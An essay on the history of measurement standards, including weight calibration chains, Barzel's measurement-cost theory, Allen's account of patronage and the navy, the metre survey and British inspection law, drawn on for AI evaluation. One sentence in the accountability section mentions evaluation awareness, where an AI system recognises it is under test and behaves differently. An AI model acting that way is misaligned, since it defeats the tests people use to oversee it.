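# How precision measurement rebuilt institutions, and what it suggests for evaluating AI

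## What a measurement standard is and why cheaper measurement can change institutions

Much of metrology, the science of measurement, concerns whether measurements made in different places agree, such as whether a kilogram in Leeds is the same as a kilogram in Lyon, and how anyone would know. From the late eighteenth century onwards, governments, scientists and manufacturers developed reference weights, rulers, clocks and electrical units, and set up offices to keep the references and inspectors to check other people's instruments. Checks that had been slow or impossible became cheap. Some economists think this changed how people organised trade, work and government, because people arrange their dealings partly around what they can verify. Companies and governments now also measure the behaviour of artificial intelligence (AI) systems, using much newer methods, and the older history may help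 show what those measurements could support.

The vocabulary is easiest to learn from a single object, a brass one-kilogram weight that a shopkeeper puts on a balance to weigh out a kilogram of flour for a customer.

### From the shop counter to the Planck constant

The mass of the flour is the *measurand*, the quantity that the shopkeeper wants to determine. The brass weight is a *measurement standard*. A measurement standard is an object, physical constant or procedure that fixes the size of a unit, and people check instruments against it. The *International vocabulary of metrology* (2012) is the field's reference dictionary, published by JCGM, a joint committee of international scientific and standards bodies. It also requires a measurement standard to have a stated value and a stated uncertainty.

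Nobody can tell by looking whether a shop weight is right, so an inspector compares it with a more accurate one. *Calibration* means comparing an instrument with a measurement standard and recording the difference. In Britain, the *Weights and Measures Act 1985* sets up a chain of these comparisons. The inspector tests the shop weight with a working standard, which the local authority checks against a local standard. The local standard stays on official premises and needs a government certificate, which lasts five years for a weight. Before issuing the certificate, officials compare the local standard with a tertiary standard. The Office for Product Safety and Standards' laboratories in Teddington do this work, according to the office's guidance *Weights and measures*. The government must revalue each tertiary standard against a secondary standard at least every two years, and each secondary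 standard at least every five years against the national primary standard, which for the kilogram is a metal cylinder.

Until May 2019, the chain of mass calibrations ended at a metal cylinder, the International Prototype of the Kilogram, kept by the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM) near Paris. BIPM's *Guide to the Consensus Value of the kilogram* (2025) explains that the cylinder's mass was one kilogram by definition, with zero uncertainty. Laboratories passed on the unit by comparing one piece of metal with the next. The kilogram is now defined by a fixed value of the Planck constant, a number from quantum physics, and laboratories need elaborate experiments to determine an object's mass from it. In one method, physicists use a Kibble balance to set the object's weight against an electromagnetic force of known size. In the other, they add up the masses of all the atoms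 in a nearly perfect silicon sphere.

When laboratories compared these experiments, some results differed by more than their stated uncertainties allowed. An *interlaboratory comparison* is meant to reveal such differences. Several laboratories measure the same thing independently, and a formula is used to judge whether their results agree within their stated uncertainties. For the kilogram, metrologists settled on an average. BIPM's *Third Consensus Value of the Kilogram to be Implemented from 1 March 2026* is based on the last three comparisons, the latest among ten institutes, and has a standard uncertainty of 20 micrograms. Laboratories whose values derive from the old prototype have to lower them by 12 micrograms per kilogram.

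*Traceability* links the shop weight to this average. It is an unbroken chain of calibrations from an instrument back to a recognised standard, with the uncertainty stated at each link. *Measurement uncertainty* is the range within which the true value is thought to lie, at a given level of confidence. It differs from error, which for a kilogram weight is how far its mass is from a kilogram. Uncertainty describes how well that difference is known.

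The International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML), an intergovernmental body that drafts model rules, grades weights by both. The figures below come from OIML's *Weights of classes E1, E2, F1, F2, M1, M1–2, M2, M2–3* (2004). Weights for general commerce are class M2, and dealers in gold and gemstones need F2. The British tiers do not match these classes one for one, but they work on the same principle.

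| Class of one-kilogram weight | Checked against | Largest permitted error | Largest permitted uncertainty (about 95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| M2 (ordinary shop) | M1 | 160 mg | 53 mg |
| M1 | F2 | 50 mg | 17 mg |
| F2 | F1 | 16 mg | 5.3 mg |
| F1 | E2 | 5 mg | 1.7 mg |
| E2 | E1 | 1.6 mg | 0.53 mg |
| E1 | national standard | 0.5 mg | 0.17 mg |
| Consensus value | Planck constant | none | 0.04 mg |

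Uncertainty accumulates from the bottom row of the table up to the shop weight in the first, but slowly, because independent uncertainties combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. Suppose the inspector knows the mass of an M1 reference weight to within 17 mg, and comparing it with the shop weight has an uncertainty of 50 mg. The combined uncertainty is √(17² + 50²), or about 53 mg, which just meets the limit. The reference's own uncertainty adds only about 3 mg to the total, so a chain can have seven links and still be useful at the shop counter. The 12-microgram correction of 2026 makes no practical difference to a grocer, whose permitted error is some 13,000 times larger.

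The uncertainty also affects which weights pass. Under OIML's rule, the measured error must be no larger than the permitted error minus the uncertainty, so an inspector who can measure only to within 53 mg must fail an M2 weight that appears to be more than 107 mg out. With a smaller uncertainty, more of the weights that are within the permitted error would pass.

JCGM warns that a traceable result may still be mistaken or too uncertain for its purpose. NIST, the American national measurement institute, leaves other organisations responsible for establishing the traceability of their own results. Customers who want assurance of a laboratory's competence look for *accreditation*, a formal finding by an outside body that a laboratory or auditor is competent for a stated task. Under the definitions used by IAS (2022), one such accrediting body, assessors judge competence against published criteria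 and for a defined scope, so accreditation for weights does not cover thermometers.

### What people mean by "standard"

English speakers use "standard" for two things that French speakers name separately. The inspector's cylinder is an *étalon*, or measurement standard, a physical object that can be put on a balance. OIML's grading of weights is a *norme*, or *documentary standard*, an agreed written procedure or specification published by a recognised body. It covers the shape, hardness and magnetism of weights as well as the errors in the table, and it binds a shopkeeper only where a government has adopted it.

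A *legal requirement* comes from a legislature and carries a penalty. Accuracy alone may not satisfy it. For the classes of equipment that the British Act covers, using even a flawless kilogram weight in trade without an official stamp is an offence. A weight may also fully meet OIML's text in a country that has never made that text law.

In AI, a *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. Researchers often call a popular benchmark "the standard", and it resembles an étalon in that everyone compares against it and a norme in that it is a written procedure. But it doesn't define a unit, so a score of 70 on one benchmark can't be converted into a score on another. The closest physical analogy is probably the hardness of steel. Engineers measure Rockwell C hardness by following a set test, and JCGM accepts a procedure as the reference for a quantity, but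 hardness numbers only rank samples and don't enter the equations that relate mass to force and energy. A *procedure-defined quantity* has no definition apart from the test used to measure it. Many AI scores seem to be of this kind, though their names (reasoning, honesty) suggest something that exists whether or not anyone runs the test.

### Barzel's account of measurement cost

The most useful theory of why better weights should change anything beyond the shop comes from economics. *Measurement Cost and the Organization of Markets* (Barzel, 1982) starts from the point that people trade only when they expect to get more than they give, so they must form some view of what is on offer. *Measurement cost* is the time and money traders spend to find out the quantity or quality of what they exchange. An orange is cheap to weigh, but the buyer wants juice, and the skin hides how much there is.

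Because measuring is costly, it is never perfect, and goods sold at the same price differ in value. Whoever finds the difference first captures it. Buyers pick through the pile for the best units. Sellers, who usually know more, can make goods seem better than they are. Barzel imagines a rope maker who strengthens only the exposed end, where customers will test it. Each side's gains come at the expense of the other side or other customers, and the effort spent getting them is lost.

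A flour shop illustrates the waste. It fills 100 bags by eye and sells each as a kilogram for £1, but the true contents are spread evenly from 900 to 1,100 grams. Anyone can weigh a bag, which takes a penny's worth of time. A customer who picks a bag without weighing gets 1,000 grams on average, while one who weighs four and keeps the heaviest gets about 1,060, or 6p more flour for 4p of effort. If the first fifty customers all do this, they spend £2 worth of time on 200 weighings. The shop still had only 100 kilograms of flour to sell, so their extra flour leaves less for the last fifty customers. If the shop had instead weighed every bag once and marked the contents, it would have done 100 weighings for £1, and customers would have had no reason to weigh the bags themselves.

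Competition therefore pushes sellers to do the sorting, Barzel argues, and to do it just finely enough that buyers stop bothering. But then the buyer has to believe the seller's label, and a good deal of commercial life looks to Barzel like a way of making that belief reasonable, or of making checks unnecessary:

- With a guarantee, a car buyer need not inspect several cars to avoid a bad one, because defects show up cheaply in use and the seller pays for them.
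- A brand name puts the seller's whole reputation behind each tin of peas, so one bad tin costs far more than its price.
- Bundling removes the choice. Customers who trust a grocer will take apples in a closed bag, filled in advance, and save the time they would have spent choosing.
- Employment solves a similar problem in production. If workers along a line each bought half-finished goods from the one before, every buyer would have to check the work of all the earlier stages. A firm checks once, and where finished work is hard to judge it pays for time and effort instead.

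If these arrangements exist partly to save on measuring, cheaper measurement should weaken the case for some of them. Barzel reasons that if the sweetness of peas were easy to measure, the tin could state it, and the canner's name would matter less. When output becomes easy to measure at some stage of production, separate firms can trade at that stage. The economist Douglas Allen has since applied this kind of reasoning to the institutions of pre-industrial Britain.

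The original paper offers little evidence for this theory. Barzel makes casual observations about cookies, royalties and law firms, and says they do not amount to a test. The effect of better measurement also depends on who gets the instrument and whether others accept its readings. If measuring gets harder for buyers alone, the model predicts that they pay less overall, because sellers no longer have to sort so finely to keep them from picking through the goods. By the same logic, cheaper measurement for buyers alone could lead to more duplicated sorting.

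Measures can also become less accurate. Suppose shoppers judge apples by redness because they cannot taste them first. Growers then have reason to use a fertiliser that reddens the fruit without improving its flavour. As growers respond to the higher price of red apples, redness loses *construct validity*, the degree to which a test measures the property it is meant to measure. Shoppers may still use colour because nothing else is easier to check. In other cases, people keep using a measure they know is flawed because records, laws and equipment depend on it, which is called *lock-in*.

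### Accountability and the question for AI

A stamped weight reassures a customer about flour as a brand does about peas, except that the customer doesn't need to know the shopkeeper. One inspector's test replaces the checks that each customer would otherwise have to make. In 2003, about £1 billion of retail goods a week were sold by measured quantity in the United Kingdom, according to the National Audit Office's *Regulation of Weights and Measures* (2003). Presumably few of the buyers weighed anything themselves.

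The stamp also makes the shopkeeper answerable. *Accountability*, in the narrow sense used here, exists when someone else's measurement can show that a named party has fallen short, and consequences follow. British law presumes that a weight found on trade premises is there for use in trade, so the occupier has to answer for it. An inspector tests the weight or, since 1999, a manufacturer, installer or repairer whom the government has approved and may audit. Using an unstamped weight is an offence, and the weight may be forfeited. Inspectors have to follow rules too. They may not use a working standard that has missed its own checks, must record every test, and must give written reasons for a refusal if asked. A shopkeeper who privately checks a weight and finds it light may have measured it well, but that check doesn't make anyone accountable.

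AI evaluation, meaning any systematic test of what an AI system can do or how it behaves, has no such ladder yet. Testers ask a system questions, or give it a task in a simulated office or computer network, and score what it does. Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, finds little metrology in the field and results that are hard to compare, and gives reasons why AI is harder to measure than a brass weight: capability and fairness have no agreed definitions, systems change as developers retrain them, and skill in one setting may not carry over to another. An AI system may also show *evaluation awareness*, the recognition that it is, or may be, under test, and behave differently as a result, which a weight on an inspector's balance does not do. The National Physical Laboratory's *The role of national metrology institutes in artificial intelligence and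 machine learning* argues that the laboratory, which maintains Britain's measurement units, could bring traceability and stated uncertainty to AI. The laboratory concedes that it cannot match the technology companies' money or pace, and that continuing checks on particular systems are probably a job for others. The history can help with a prior question, which is what else had to be in place before cheap, dependable measurement changed whom people trusted and who answered to whom, and how much of that AI evaluation has.

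## Before 1800: trust and local measures where performance could not be checked

In Europe before 1800, people measured a bushel of grain with a tub, and tubs varied in size. The Polish historian Witold Kula described the variety in *Measures and Men* (1970, in English 1986). Neighbouring towns used different tubs for the same grain, some trades had their own, and many lords kept one for collecting rent. Custom also determined how full the tub had to be. The measurer levelled the grain with a stick for a level bushel and left the cone of grain above the rim for a heaped one.

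The heap could add a lot of grain, depending on the shape of the tub. Loose wheat settles at a slope of roughly 27 degrees, so the cone adds about a twelfth to a tub as wide as it is deep, and about a third to a tub four times as wide as it is deep. A lord could therefore raise the rent by ordering a wider, shallower tub, without changing the number of bushels due or the tub's level capacity. Anyone who took in grain heaped and gave it out level kept the difference. Kula treats control over measures as a form of power. Peasants resented that control, and French villagers complained about their lords' measures in the lists of grievances they drew up in 1789, shortly before the reform that produced the metre.

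Local measures had honest uses too. In many regions people described a field by the number of days a team needed to plough it. A day's ploughing covered less ground on heavy clay than on light soil, so the unit had no fixed area, but farmers could use it to judge how much work a field would take. Such units worked for neighbours who knew the soil and the tub, but a tax official or a distant buyer had little way of comparing one village's figures with another's.

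### Luck, effort and hostage capital

Rulers had a similar difficulty with the people who worked for them. *The Institutional Revolution* (Allen, 2011) studies Britain between about 1500 and 1850, using Barzel's idea that people organise their dealings around what they can easily measure. Time, distance, weight and effort were all hard to measure then, and weather, disease and bad roads affected almost every undertaking. When a district sent in too little tax, the harvest might have failed or the collector might have pocketed the money. An employer who cannot tell luck from effort cannot sensibly pay by results, and one who dismisses people for bad results will dismiss many who were only unlucky.

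According to Allen's *Purchase, Patronage, and Professions*, European governments before the nineteenth century filled virtually all civil offices by patronage or venality. Patronage meant giving the office to someone the patron trusted. In Allen's account, the Crown used it where an office-holder could profit by acting against the Crown's interests. Venality meant selling the office and letting the buyer keep what it earned. It suited offices in which the buyer's interests matched the Crown's, because a lazy buyer lost his own money.

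Patronage needed a supply of trustworthy people. Allen (2009), in *A theory of the pre-modern British aristocracy*, argues that aristocrats met this need by putting their wealth into *hostage capital*, meaning assets that lose their value if the owner falls from favour. They built remote country houses on land they could not legally sell or divide, gave expensive parties, married outside the merchant class and learned Latin rather than bookkeeping. Panickssery, in *Aristocracy and Hostage Capital*, quotes Allen's figure that 72% of peers' children in the later eighteenth century went to one of four schools. A disgraced aristocrat had few skills or friends that were useful in trade. Allen also explains duelling as a test of whether a man had invested in aristocratic honour.

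When theft is hard to detect, the Crown would want servants with much to lose. Suppose an official can steal £100 and the Crown discovers one theft in twenty. Stealing is profitable on average unless the official would lose more than £2,000 when caught. An earl has that much to lose, but a clerk with £50 does not. If better records let the Crown discover half of all thefts, the necessary loss falls to £200, and the threat of losing a steady salary may be enough. The Crown can then recruit from a much larger part of the population, choose candidates by examination and pay them wages. On this reasoning, better measurement should end the aristocrats' hold on office and remove the reason for duels and unsaleable estates.

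One of Panickssery's readers objected that the size of a punishment hardly matters if nobody can tell whether an official is doing the job well, and that if somebody can tell, fines or execution should work as well as social ruin. *The Institutional Revolution* (Langlois 2013), a review essay named after the book, offers the partial answer that a patron rewarded or punished a long pattern of conduct instead of any single act. Suppose a patron knows that a district ought to yield £10,000 a year, that luck moves the figure by about £2,000 either way, and that the collector skims £1,000. He can learn almost nothing from one year's return. Over sixteen years, luck's effect on the average shrinks to about £500 either way, and a shortfall of £1,000 starts to look suspicious. The patron could then dismiss the collector without the proof of a particular theft that a court would want.

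### Warships, commissions and lighthouses

A naval captain far from London had good reasons to avoid a battle. Officers received *prize money*, a share of the value of the ships they captured, and merchant ships were safer targets than warships. A captain who let an enemy warship escape could blame the wind, and the Admiralty, which ran the navy, had little means of contradicting him. The navy's disciplinary code, the Articles of War, therefore required captains always to engage an enemy vessel and allowed no excuse for inaction. The rule must sometimes have forced captains into fights they would have done better to avoid, but the Admiralty could easily find out whether a captain had fought and hardly ever whether he had been right not to. Junior officers also kept watch on their captains, and penalties were severe. In 1757 the navy shot Admiral John Byng for failing to do his utmost against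 the French off Minorca.

Accurate clocks later let ships find their position at sea, and steam engines made them less dependent on the wind. If Allen is right, both should have weakened the case for a rule that accepted no excuses, because the Admiralty could more easily check a captain's story and judge his decision directly.

The army sold its commissions, and officers below the top ranks could resell them. Officers shared in the spoils of victory, so those who expected to fight well had the most reason to pay. Koyama (2012), in a review of the book, finds this argument convincing. The navy couldn't copy the system because a captain who had bought his ship would have used it to chase merchant ships. On land, commanders could watch their officers more closely, and they forbade looting that had nothing to do with battle. Once superiors could compare officers' performance with reasonable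 effort, they could promote the best directly and would no longer need the price of a commission to sort good officers from bad.

Some contemporaries thought that the price of a commission was a poor way to select officers. Woodall's *The Abolition of Purchase in the British Army* quotes Major-General Sir James Craig, who complained in 1793 that no young officer cared whether his commanders approved of his conduct, because his promotion depended on his friends' money. The government abolished the purchase of commissions only in 1871, after decades of better clocks and maps.

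Private lighthouses fit the thesis less well, because improved technology seems to have made a kind of measurement harder. *The Institutional Revolution*, a Marginal Revolution blog post on the book, reports Allen's view that the lighthouses worked well while ships stayed close to the coast, and less well once better sails let ships take longer and more varied routes. Presumably it then became harder to tell which ships benefited from a given light.

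Other researchers have tested the navy case most thoroughly. *Encouraging Others*, a discussion paper that uses records of 963 courts martial, reports that Byng's relatives fought markedly better after his execution, and that captains related to other convicted officers also improved sharply. Officers who still had other important connections improved little. This supports Allen's idea that connections were an asset whose loss could discipline people. It also suggests that well-connected officers had some protection against disgrace, which fits poorly with the idea that the Crown chose them because they were easy to punish.

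Patronage did produce good officers. Voth and Xu's *Patronage for Productivity*, a study of more than 5,800 naval officers, found that those promoted with family connections outperformed those without. Their later paper, *Legacy on Deck*, found that the sons of naval officers captured a third more enemy ships than other officers, even when the father or other patron had died, and that better ships or postings did not explain the gap. But Voth and Xu also raise a rival explanation, that people who make appointments may know more about their relatives' abilities. If so, patronage worked by providing information about skill, and hostage capital mattered less. The Admiralty also seems to have formed some view of competence by other means. A sufficiently incompetent captain could find himself ashore on half pay with no chance of prize money, as Friedman points out in *History, Institutions and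 Economics*.

### McCloskey's objection about size

Allen also uses these changes to explain why economic growth was slow during the early Industrial Revolution and became sustained only after about 1850. As Koyama reports the argument, society could not fully benefit from the new machines until modern institutions had replaced the old ones. The economic historian Deirdre McCloskey admires the book but rejects this argument completely, and complains in *A Neo-Institutionalism of Measurement, Without Measurement* (2013) that Allen never estimates how large any of the effects were.

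McCloskey estimates the gain to the nation by multiplying an activity's share of national income by the percentage improvement in its efficiency. If public administration made up 10% of the economy and better measurement made it 20% more efficient, both generous assumptions, national income would rise by 2%. Since 1800, income per head in the richest countries has risen at least tenfold, an increase of 900%, and McCloskey reckons the rise may be nearer a hundredfold after allowing for better goods. McCloskey made a similar calculation in the 1970s for enclosure, the conversion of England's open fields into separate private holdings, and found the national effect trivial.

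Comparisons with other places also count against the growth claim. Chicago was the fastest-growing city in the world between 1870 and 1900, while its government ran on patronage. Japan's samurai had honour, duels and a tradition of service, but Japan did not become rich until much later. To defend the claim, Allen would need to show that better administration had large indirect effects on private business, and explain why it had them in Britain in particular. McCloskey's own explanation, a new respect for merchants and inventors, is also difficult to measure, but the objection doesn't depend on it.

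McCloskey also doubts that measuring performance has become easier. A London merchant in 1700 could watch almost everyone in the warehouse, whereas an executive at Macy's, the department store chain, has 166,000 employees. Nobody can say what one extra ticket agent adds to an airline's output during a storm, or what one professor adds to a university's. This is a weaker argument than the one about size. Large firms may exist partly because tills, time clocks and stock records let managers supervise more people, so the difficulty of managing 166,000 employees doesn't show that a single shop assistant has become harder to check. The argument does count against Allen's view that the modern world has replaced trust with measurement. Hospitals and universities still rely heavily on professional duty, for much the same reason that the Admiralty relied on honour.

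McCloskey also makes a fair point about dates. Allen links the decline of the old master-servant relationship between 1750 and 1850 to cheaper timepieces, but European church clocks had been ringing the hours since the thirteenth century. Their bells were enough to time a working day, though not to find longitude at sea.

### Other causes of the new administration

The thesis holds up better as an account of how governments recruited and supervised people. Its weakest case is probably the police. Before the nineteenth century, victims of theft in England mostly had to pursue and prosecute the thief themselves. Allen argues that this made sense while goods were distinctive enough for owners to recognise their own, and that it broke down when manufacturers began making identical goods. Koyama calls the theory ingenious but finds little direct evidence for it. Horse theft, for example, features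 prominently in the crime advertisements of the time, and horses are not standardised. Allen also leaves out the fierce political opposition to a public police force, which lasted into the 1820s. Koyama expects scholars to treat the book's arguments as "insightful and intriguing hypotheses" rather than as the definitive explanation.

Some critics would go further and call them just-so stories, since a clever economist can invent a useful purpose for almost any odd custom. Langlois defends Allen's method of asking which economic problem an institution solved. On this view, it takes a stronger explanation to defeat a weak one. In the comments on Crooked Timber's *Rum, Sodomy and the Nash*, a commenter who was evidently Allen defended the navy paper more specifically, writing that its theory also explained why privateers, private ships licensed to raid enemy trade, had no such rules, and why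 the navy did not sell commissions as the army did. These are real tests, because a story made up to fit only the Articles of War would not have to explain either fact.

Langlois thinks the growth of markets and of the state is a stronger explanation. Allen's book cites estimates that the British civil service grew from about 2,500 people in 1688 to 16,000 in 1760, and it had 167,628 by 1914. Patrons could not have known that many candidates personally, however well or badly anyone measured their work. China is harder for Allen to explain, because it selected officials by examination well before Britain did, with measurement and communication technology no better than Europe's in Allen's period. Langlois suggests that China's ruling elite was more stable and centralised, and so had less need for costly proofs of loyalty.

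Sometimes a new technology made quality harder to check, and traders created a standard in response. Before the railways, farmers in the American Midwest shipped wheat in sacks, and buyers knew whose wheat they were getting. Railways and mechanical grain elevators made it much cheaper to move wheat in bulk, but bulk storage mixed many farmers' grain together, so buyers could no longer judge quality by a farmer's reputation. The Chicago exchange then paid to set up standard grades, persuaded farmers and buyers to use them, and commissioned inspectors. Langlois thinks Allen overlooks production costs such as those of moving wheat, and gives the early factories as another example. Allen says that owners built them in the countryside to keep workers from stealing materials. Langlois replies that owners went there for water power, and moved to the towns when steam engines made that possible.

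Allen (2013), in *In defence of the institutional revolution*, replied that some of the critics had not fully appreciated Ronald Coase's approach and that most of their historical objections were mistaken. Coase, an economist, argued that the form of an institution depends on the costs of making and enforcing agreements. Klein (2013), in *Symposium on Allen’s Institutional Revolution*, quotes a passage from the reply in which Allen suggests that even Coase had not fully grasped his own argument thirty years after making it. Coase's reasoning helps explain why the navy and the army, serving the same Crown, chose their officers so differently, but it can't by itself provide the magnitudes that McCloskey asked for.

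Politics also affected how quickly the old arrangements ended. In 1870 the British government forced merit-based hiring on a large part of the civil service. Brufal (2025), in *Resisting reform in the public sector*, compiled records of thousands of people who joined between 1864 and 1875. Patronage declined in the departments covered by the reform, but it survived where a department had enough practical power to resist. All these departments had access to the same clocks, weights and examinations, so measurement cannot explain why some gave up patronage sooner. Measurement was probably one of several causes of the change in British administration, along with the growth of the state and pressure from reformers. The evidence does not support the larger claim that measurement made the modern world rich.

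## The metre, uniform weights and the first inspectors, 1790 to 1878

French reformers in the 1790s wanted units that no lord or town could enlarge. Other towns and countries would have had little reason to accept the measures of Paris, so the chemist Antoine Lavoisier, the physicist Pierre-Simon Laplace and their colleagues looked for a unit in nature. They defined the metre as one ten-millionth of the distance from the North Pole to the equator, and in 1792 the government sent two astronomers to measure it. *The Mis-measure Of All Things* recounts the survey. Its author, the historian Ken Alder, found one astronomer's letters under seal in the Paris Observatory.

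### The survey and the platinum bar

Jean-Baptiste Delambre and Pierre Méchain surveyed the north-south line through Paris from Dunkirk to Barcelona. Delambre took the part north of Rodez, and Méchain the mountainous part south of it. They picked out church towers and hilltops, often about forty miles apart, and measured the angles of the triangles between them. A surveyor who knows one side of a triangle and its angles can calculate the other two sides, and can use one of those to start the next triangle. Delambre and Méchain therefore had to lay rulers along only a small part of the route. They measured the latitude of each end by the stars to find out what fraction of the Earth's circumference the line covered.

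They had covered less than ten of the ninety degrees between the equator and the pole, so scientists had to scale up the result more than ninefold and allow for the Earth's flattening at the poles. In *Getting the measure of a turbulent triangle*, published in Times Higher Education, a reviewer of Alder's book thought the choice of so short an arc had more to do with nationalism than reason.

An error of one second (1/3,600 of a degree, or about 31 metres on the ground) in the latitude difference between Dunkirk and Barcelona would change the metre by about 0.03 mm. Méchain measured Barcelona's latitude from a fortress during the first winter. War between France and Spain then kept him in the city, and he repeated the measurement from his hotel, a mile away. The results disagreed, and he could not find out why. Afraid for his reputation, he hid the hotel observations, stayed in southern France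 for years, and gave his colleagues only summary figures when he returned. The scientists from several countries who met in Paris to check the survey therefore could not have found the problem. In 1799 the government adopted their value and deposited a platinum bar of that length in the national archives.

After Méchain died in 1804, Delambre found the hidden observations among his papers and published them. Delambre argued that the Earth was irregular. Astronomers measure latitude from the vertical, and uneven masses underground pull a plumb line slightly to one side, so careful observers at two nearby places can get results that don't match. This discovery undermined the definition of the metre, because if each north-south line has a slightly different length, a survey of one cannot give a length that holds for the whole Earth.

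Modern measurements put the distance from the pole to the equator at about 10,002 kilometres, so the metre is about 0.2 mm shorter than its makers intended, or two parts in ten thousand. Scientists kept it because, according to Alder, any change would have caused economic and scientific chaos. Each later definition, including the present one based on the speed of light, preserves the length found in the 1790s. A corrected metre would also have needed correcting again after the next survey. This lock-in was unusually harmless because a cloth merchant needed a metre that matched everyone else's, whether or not it matched the Earth.

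### French resistance to the new units

After a law of 7 April 1795, the French government distributed provisional metre bars based on a survey from 1740, without waiting for the astronomers to finish their survey. Most people went on using the *livre* (a pound) and the *aune* (a cloth measure). In 1812 Napoleon let shops return to the old names and fractions, but with metric definitions, such as a livre of 500 grams. A law of 1837 ended this compromise by making metric units compulsory from the start of 1840. Alder thinks the country did not fully convert until the end of the First World War.

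French villagers had complained of their lords' measures in 1789, but they had asked for honest bushels, not for the new units they now resisted. Alder points out that the old units were part of how people valued labour and goods, and that people distrusted the open markets the reformers hoped to create. Someone who knew what a livre of bread ought to cost had to trust the baker's conversion once the baker changed to kilograms. The inconvenience was immediate and fell on everyone, while the gains probably went mostly to merchants who traded between distant towns and to officials who compared those towns' accounts. A shopkeeper who changed before neighbouring shops did would only have confused customers.

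This helps to explain why the law of 1837 worked better than the law of 1795. By the middle of the century more French people had been to school, lived in cities and bought goods that came by rail, and Alder gives these changes much of the credit. Because they came at about the same time as compulsion, it is hard to say how much the law achieved on its own. The United States already had fairly consistent measures, so Americans had less to gain from the metre, and Thomas Jefferson could not persuade them to adopt it.

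### Britain's standards and the fire of 1834

Parliament moved more cautiously. Its Act of 1824 defined the imperial yard, pound and gallon, but still let people trade in local measures if their ratio to the imperial ones was common knowledge. The economic historian Aashish Velkar, in his doctoral thesis, *Markets, Standards and Transactions* (2008), traces the reform mainly to individual members of Parliament and men of science. Government departments took an interest only later.

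The British reformers also looked to nature, keeping the existing yard but defining how to replace it from a pendulum if it were ever lost. A pendulum that beat seconds at the latitude of London, in a vacuum and at sea level, would be 39.1393 inches long. In October 1834 workmen burning old Exchequer tallies set fire to the Houses of Parliament, where the standards were kept, apparently by overheating the furnaces of the House of Lords. By then scientists had come to doubt the pendulum, because its rate depends on the local strength of gravity. A pendulum that beats seconds is about 3 mm shorter at the equator than in London. Correcting a real pendulum to the ideal conditions in the Act also proved less certain than the reformers had supposed.

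Parliament gave up on using a pendulum to restore the yard, and scientists instead made a new standard by comparing surviving copies of the old one. In 1855 a bronze bar and a platinum weight became the legal yard and pound. Officials kept copies at the Royal Mint, the Royal Society and the Greenwich observatory, and walled up another set in the new palace at Westminster.

Two months before the fire, Parliament had also decided to check the weights in shops. *An Act to amend and render more effectual Two Acts* (1834) abolished heaped measure because it varied too much, and prohibited local measures. It also stopped the stamping of lead and pewter weights, because soft metal made fraud easy. County magistrates had to obtain verified copies of the standards and appoint inspectors to look after them. Each inspector put up £100 as security for good conduct, recorded every comparison in a book,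 and charged fees on a fixed scale. Parliament replaced the Act in 1835 with a similar one, which remained the main law until 1878.

Officials had checked measures long before this. Velkar notes that the clerk of the market did much the same work in the Middle Ages, and London had employed public coal measurers since the fourteenth century. But Parliament now required every county to have the equipment and someone to use it.

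The Exchequer had kept the national standards since the earliest known times. In 1866 Parliament gave them to the Board of Trade, where a Standards Department under a Warden of the Standards reported to Parliament each year. The Weights and Measures Act of 1878 combined the scattered laws into one.

### Stamps, visits and fines

The barrister George Crispe Whiteley explained the new rules to traders and inspectors in *The Law Relating to Weights, Measures, and Weighing Machines* (1879). A grocer who bought a one-pound weight had to have it stamped. The inspector compared it with the county's reference weight, stamped it if the two agreed, and took a fee. The reference weight had to be checked by the Board of Trade, or against another recently verified standard, at least every five years, and a reference measure such as a bushel at least every ten. The government set a tolerance for these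 references by an order of February 1879. The clause that punished traders for a "false or unjust" weight gave no tolerance, so inspectors and magistrates presumably had to decide which errors were too small to matter.

A stamp showed only that a weight was accurate when tested. The weight could wear afterwards, or a dishonest grocer could file it down. An inspector with written authority from a magistrate could therefore enter a shop at any reasonable time and examine the weights in use. A trader who hid the weights or obstructed the inspector faced a fine of up to £5. A trader with an unjust weight could be fined £5, or £10 for a second offence within five years, and the inspector could seize the weight. Any sale made with it was void.

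Earlier inspectors had sometimes struggled to show that a trader had used a bad weight rather than just owned one. The 1878 Act removed most of that difficulty with the presumption, still part of British law, that a weight on trade premises is there for use. Its wording also closed a gap that a court had noticed in 1873 when declining to convict a street seller whose scale cheated only the seller. The gap mattered because a scrap dealer who buys with such a scale cheats every customer.

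A grocer who sold £2 of goods a day with weights half an ounce light in the pound would gain about 1s 3d a day, or nearly £19 over 300 working days. A £5 fine would cancel that gain only if the inspector caught the grocer about every three months. If inspectors came less often, losing customers after a public conviction was probably a greater deterrent than the fine. Honest rivals also had a reason to report short weights, and under the 1834 Act an informer in England, Wales or Ireland could receive half the penalty.

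The inspectors were accountable too. They could be penalised for misconduct, and a magistrate had to witness any local check of their reference weights. Anyone who asked in writing and paid the reasonable cost could have the county's standards brought out for examination. A convicted trader could appeal to a higher court.

Inspectors could act only when a seller claimed to be selling a definite quantity. Whiteley reassured publicans that a "glass of beer" was still legal, since neither side had claimed that it held any particular amount. Wine bottles also varied in size, because glassmakers could not make them all alike.

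### One price for four quantities

Inspectors could confirm that a bushel tub was the right size, but they could not supervise how every seller filled it. In 1877–78 the Board of Trade tested how much the filling method mattered, using a measure of grain whose true weight was 57 lb 2 oz. A flat stick drawn across the rim left 57 lb 3 oz in the tub, and a round roller left 57 lb 9 oz. When the testers used the roller and then shook the tub, it held 62 lb 15 oz.

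The table uses those figures for an imaginary sale of 100 bushels of wheat at seven shillings a bushel, or £35 in all. It counts the heap as an extra quarter of a bushel, the usual amount by the early eighteenth century according to Velkar. The last row uses a contract that fixes the bushel at 63 lb, as some buyers in Sheffield did around 1830.

| How the parties measure a bushel | Wheat in one bushel | Wheat for £35 | Cost of 1,000 lb |
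|---|---|---|---|
| Level, with a flat stick | 57.2 lb | 5,719 lb | £6.12 |
| Level, with a roller, then shaken | 62.9 lb | 6,294 lb | £5.56 |
| Heaped by a quarter | 71.5 lb | 7,148 lb | £4.90 |
| By weight, at 63 lb | 63.0 lb | 6,300 lb | £5.56 |

Even if all three tubs were exact imperial bushels, a merchant who bought by the heaped bushel and sold by the level one would have about 1,430 lb of wheat left over, worth nearly £9 at the selling price.

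Something similar happened with coke, a fuel made from coal, after Parliament abolished heaped measures. Whiteley reports that the big London gas companies went on filling a three-bushel sack as if each bushel were heaped, while retail dealers generally used level bushels. The gas companies' sack held 8,446 cubic inches, 27% more than the dealers' 6,655. Lawyers could not agree on which sack was right, and the 1878 Act left the sack out of its list of legal measures.

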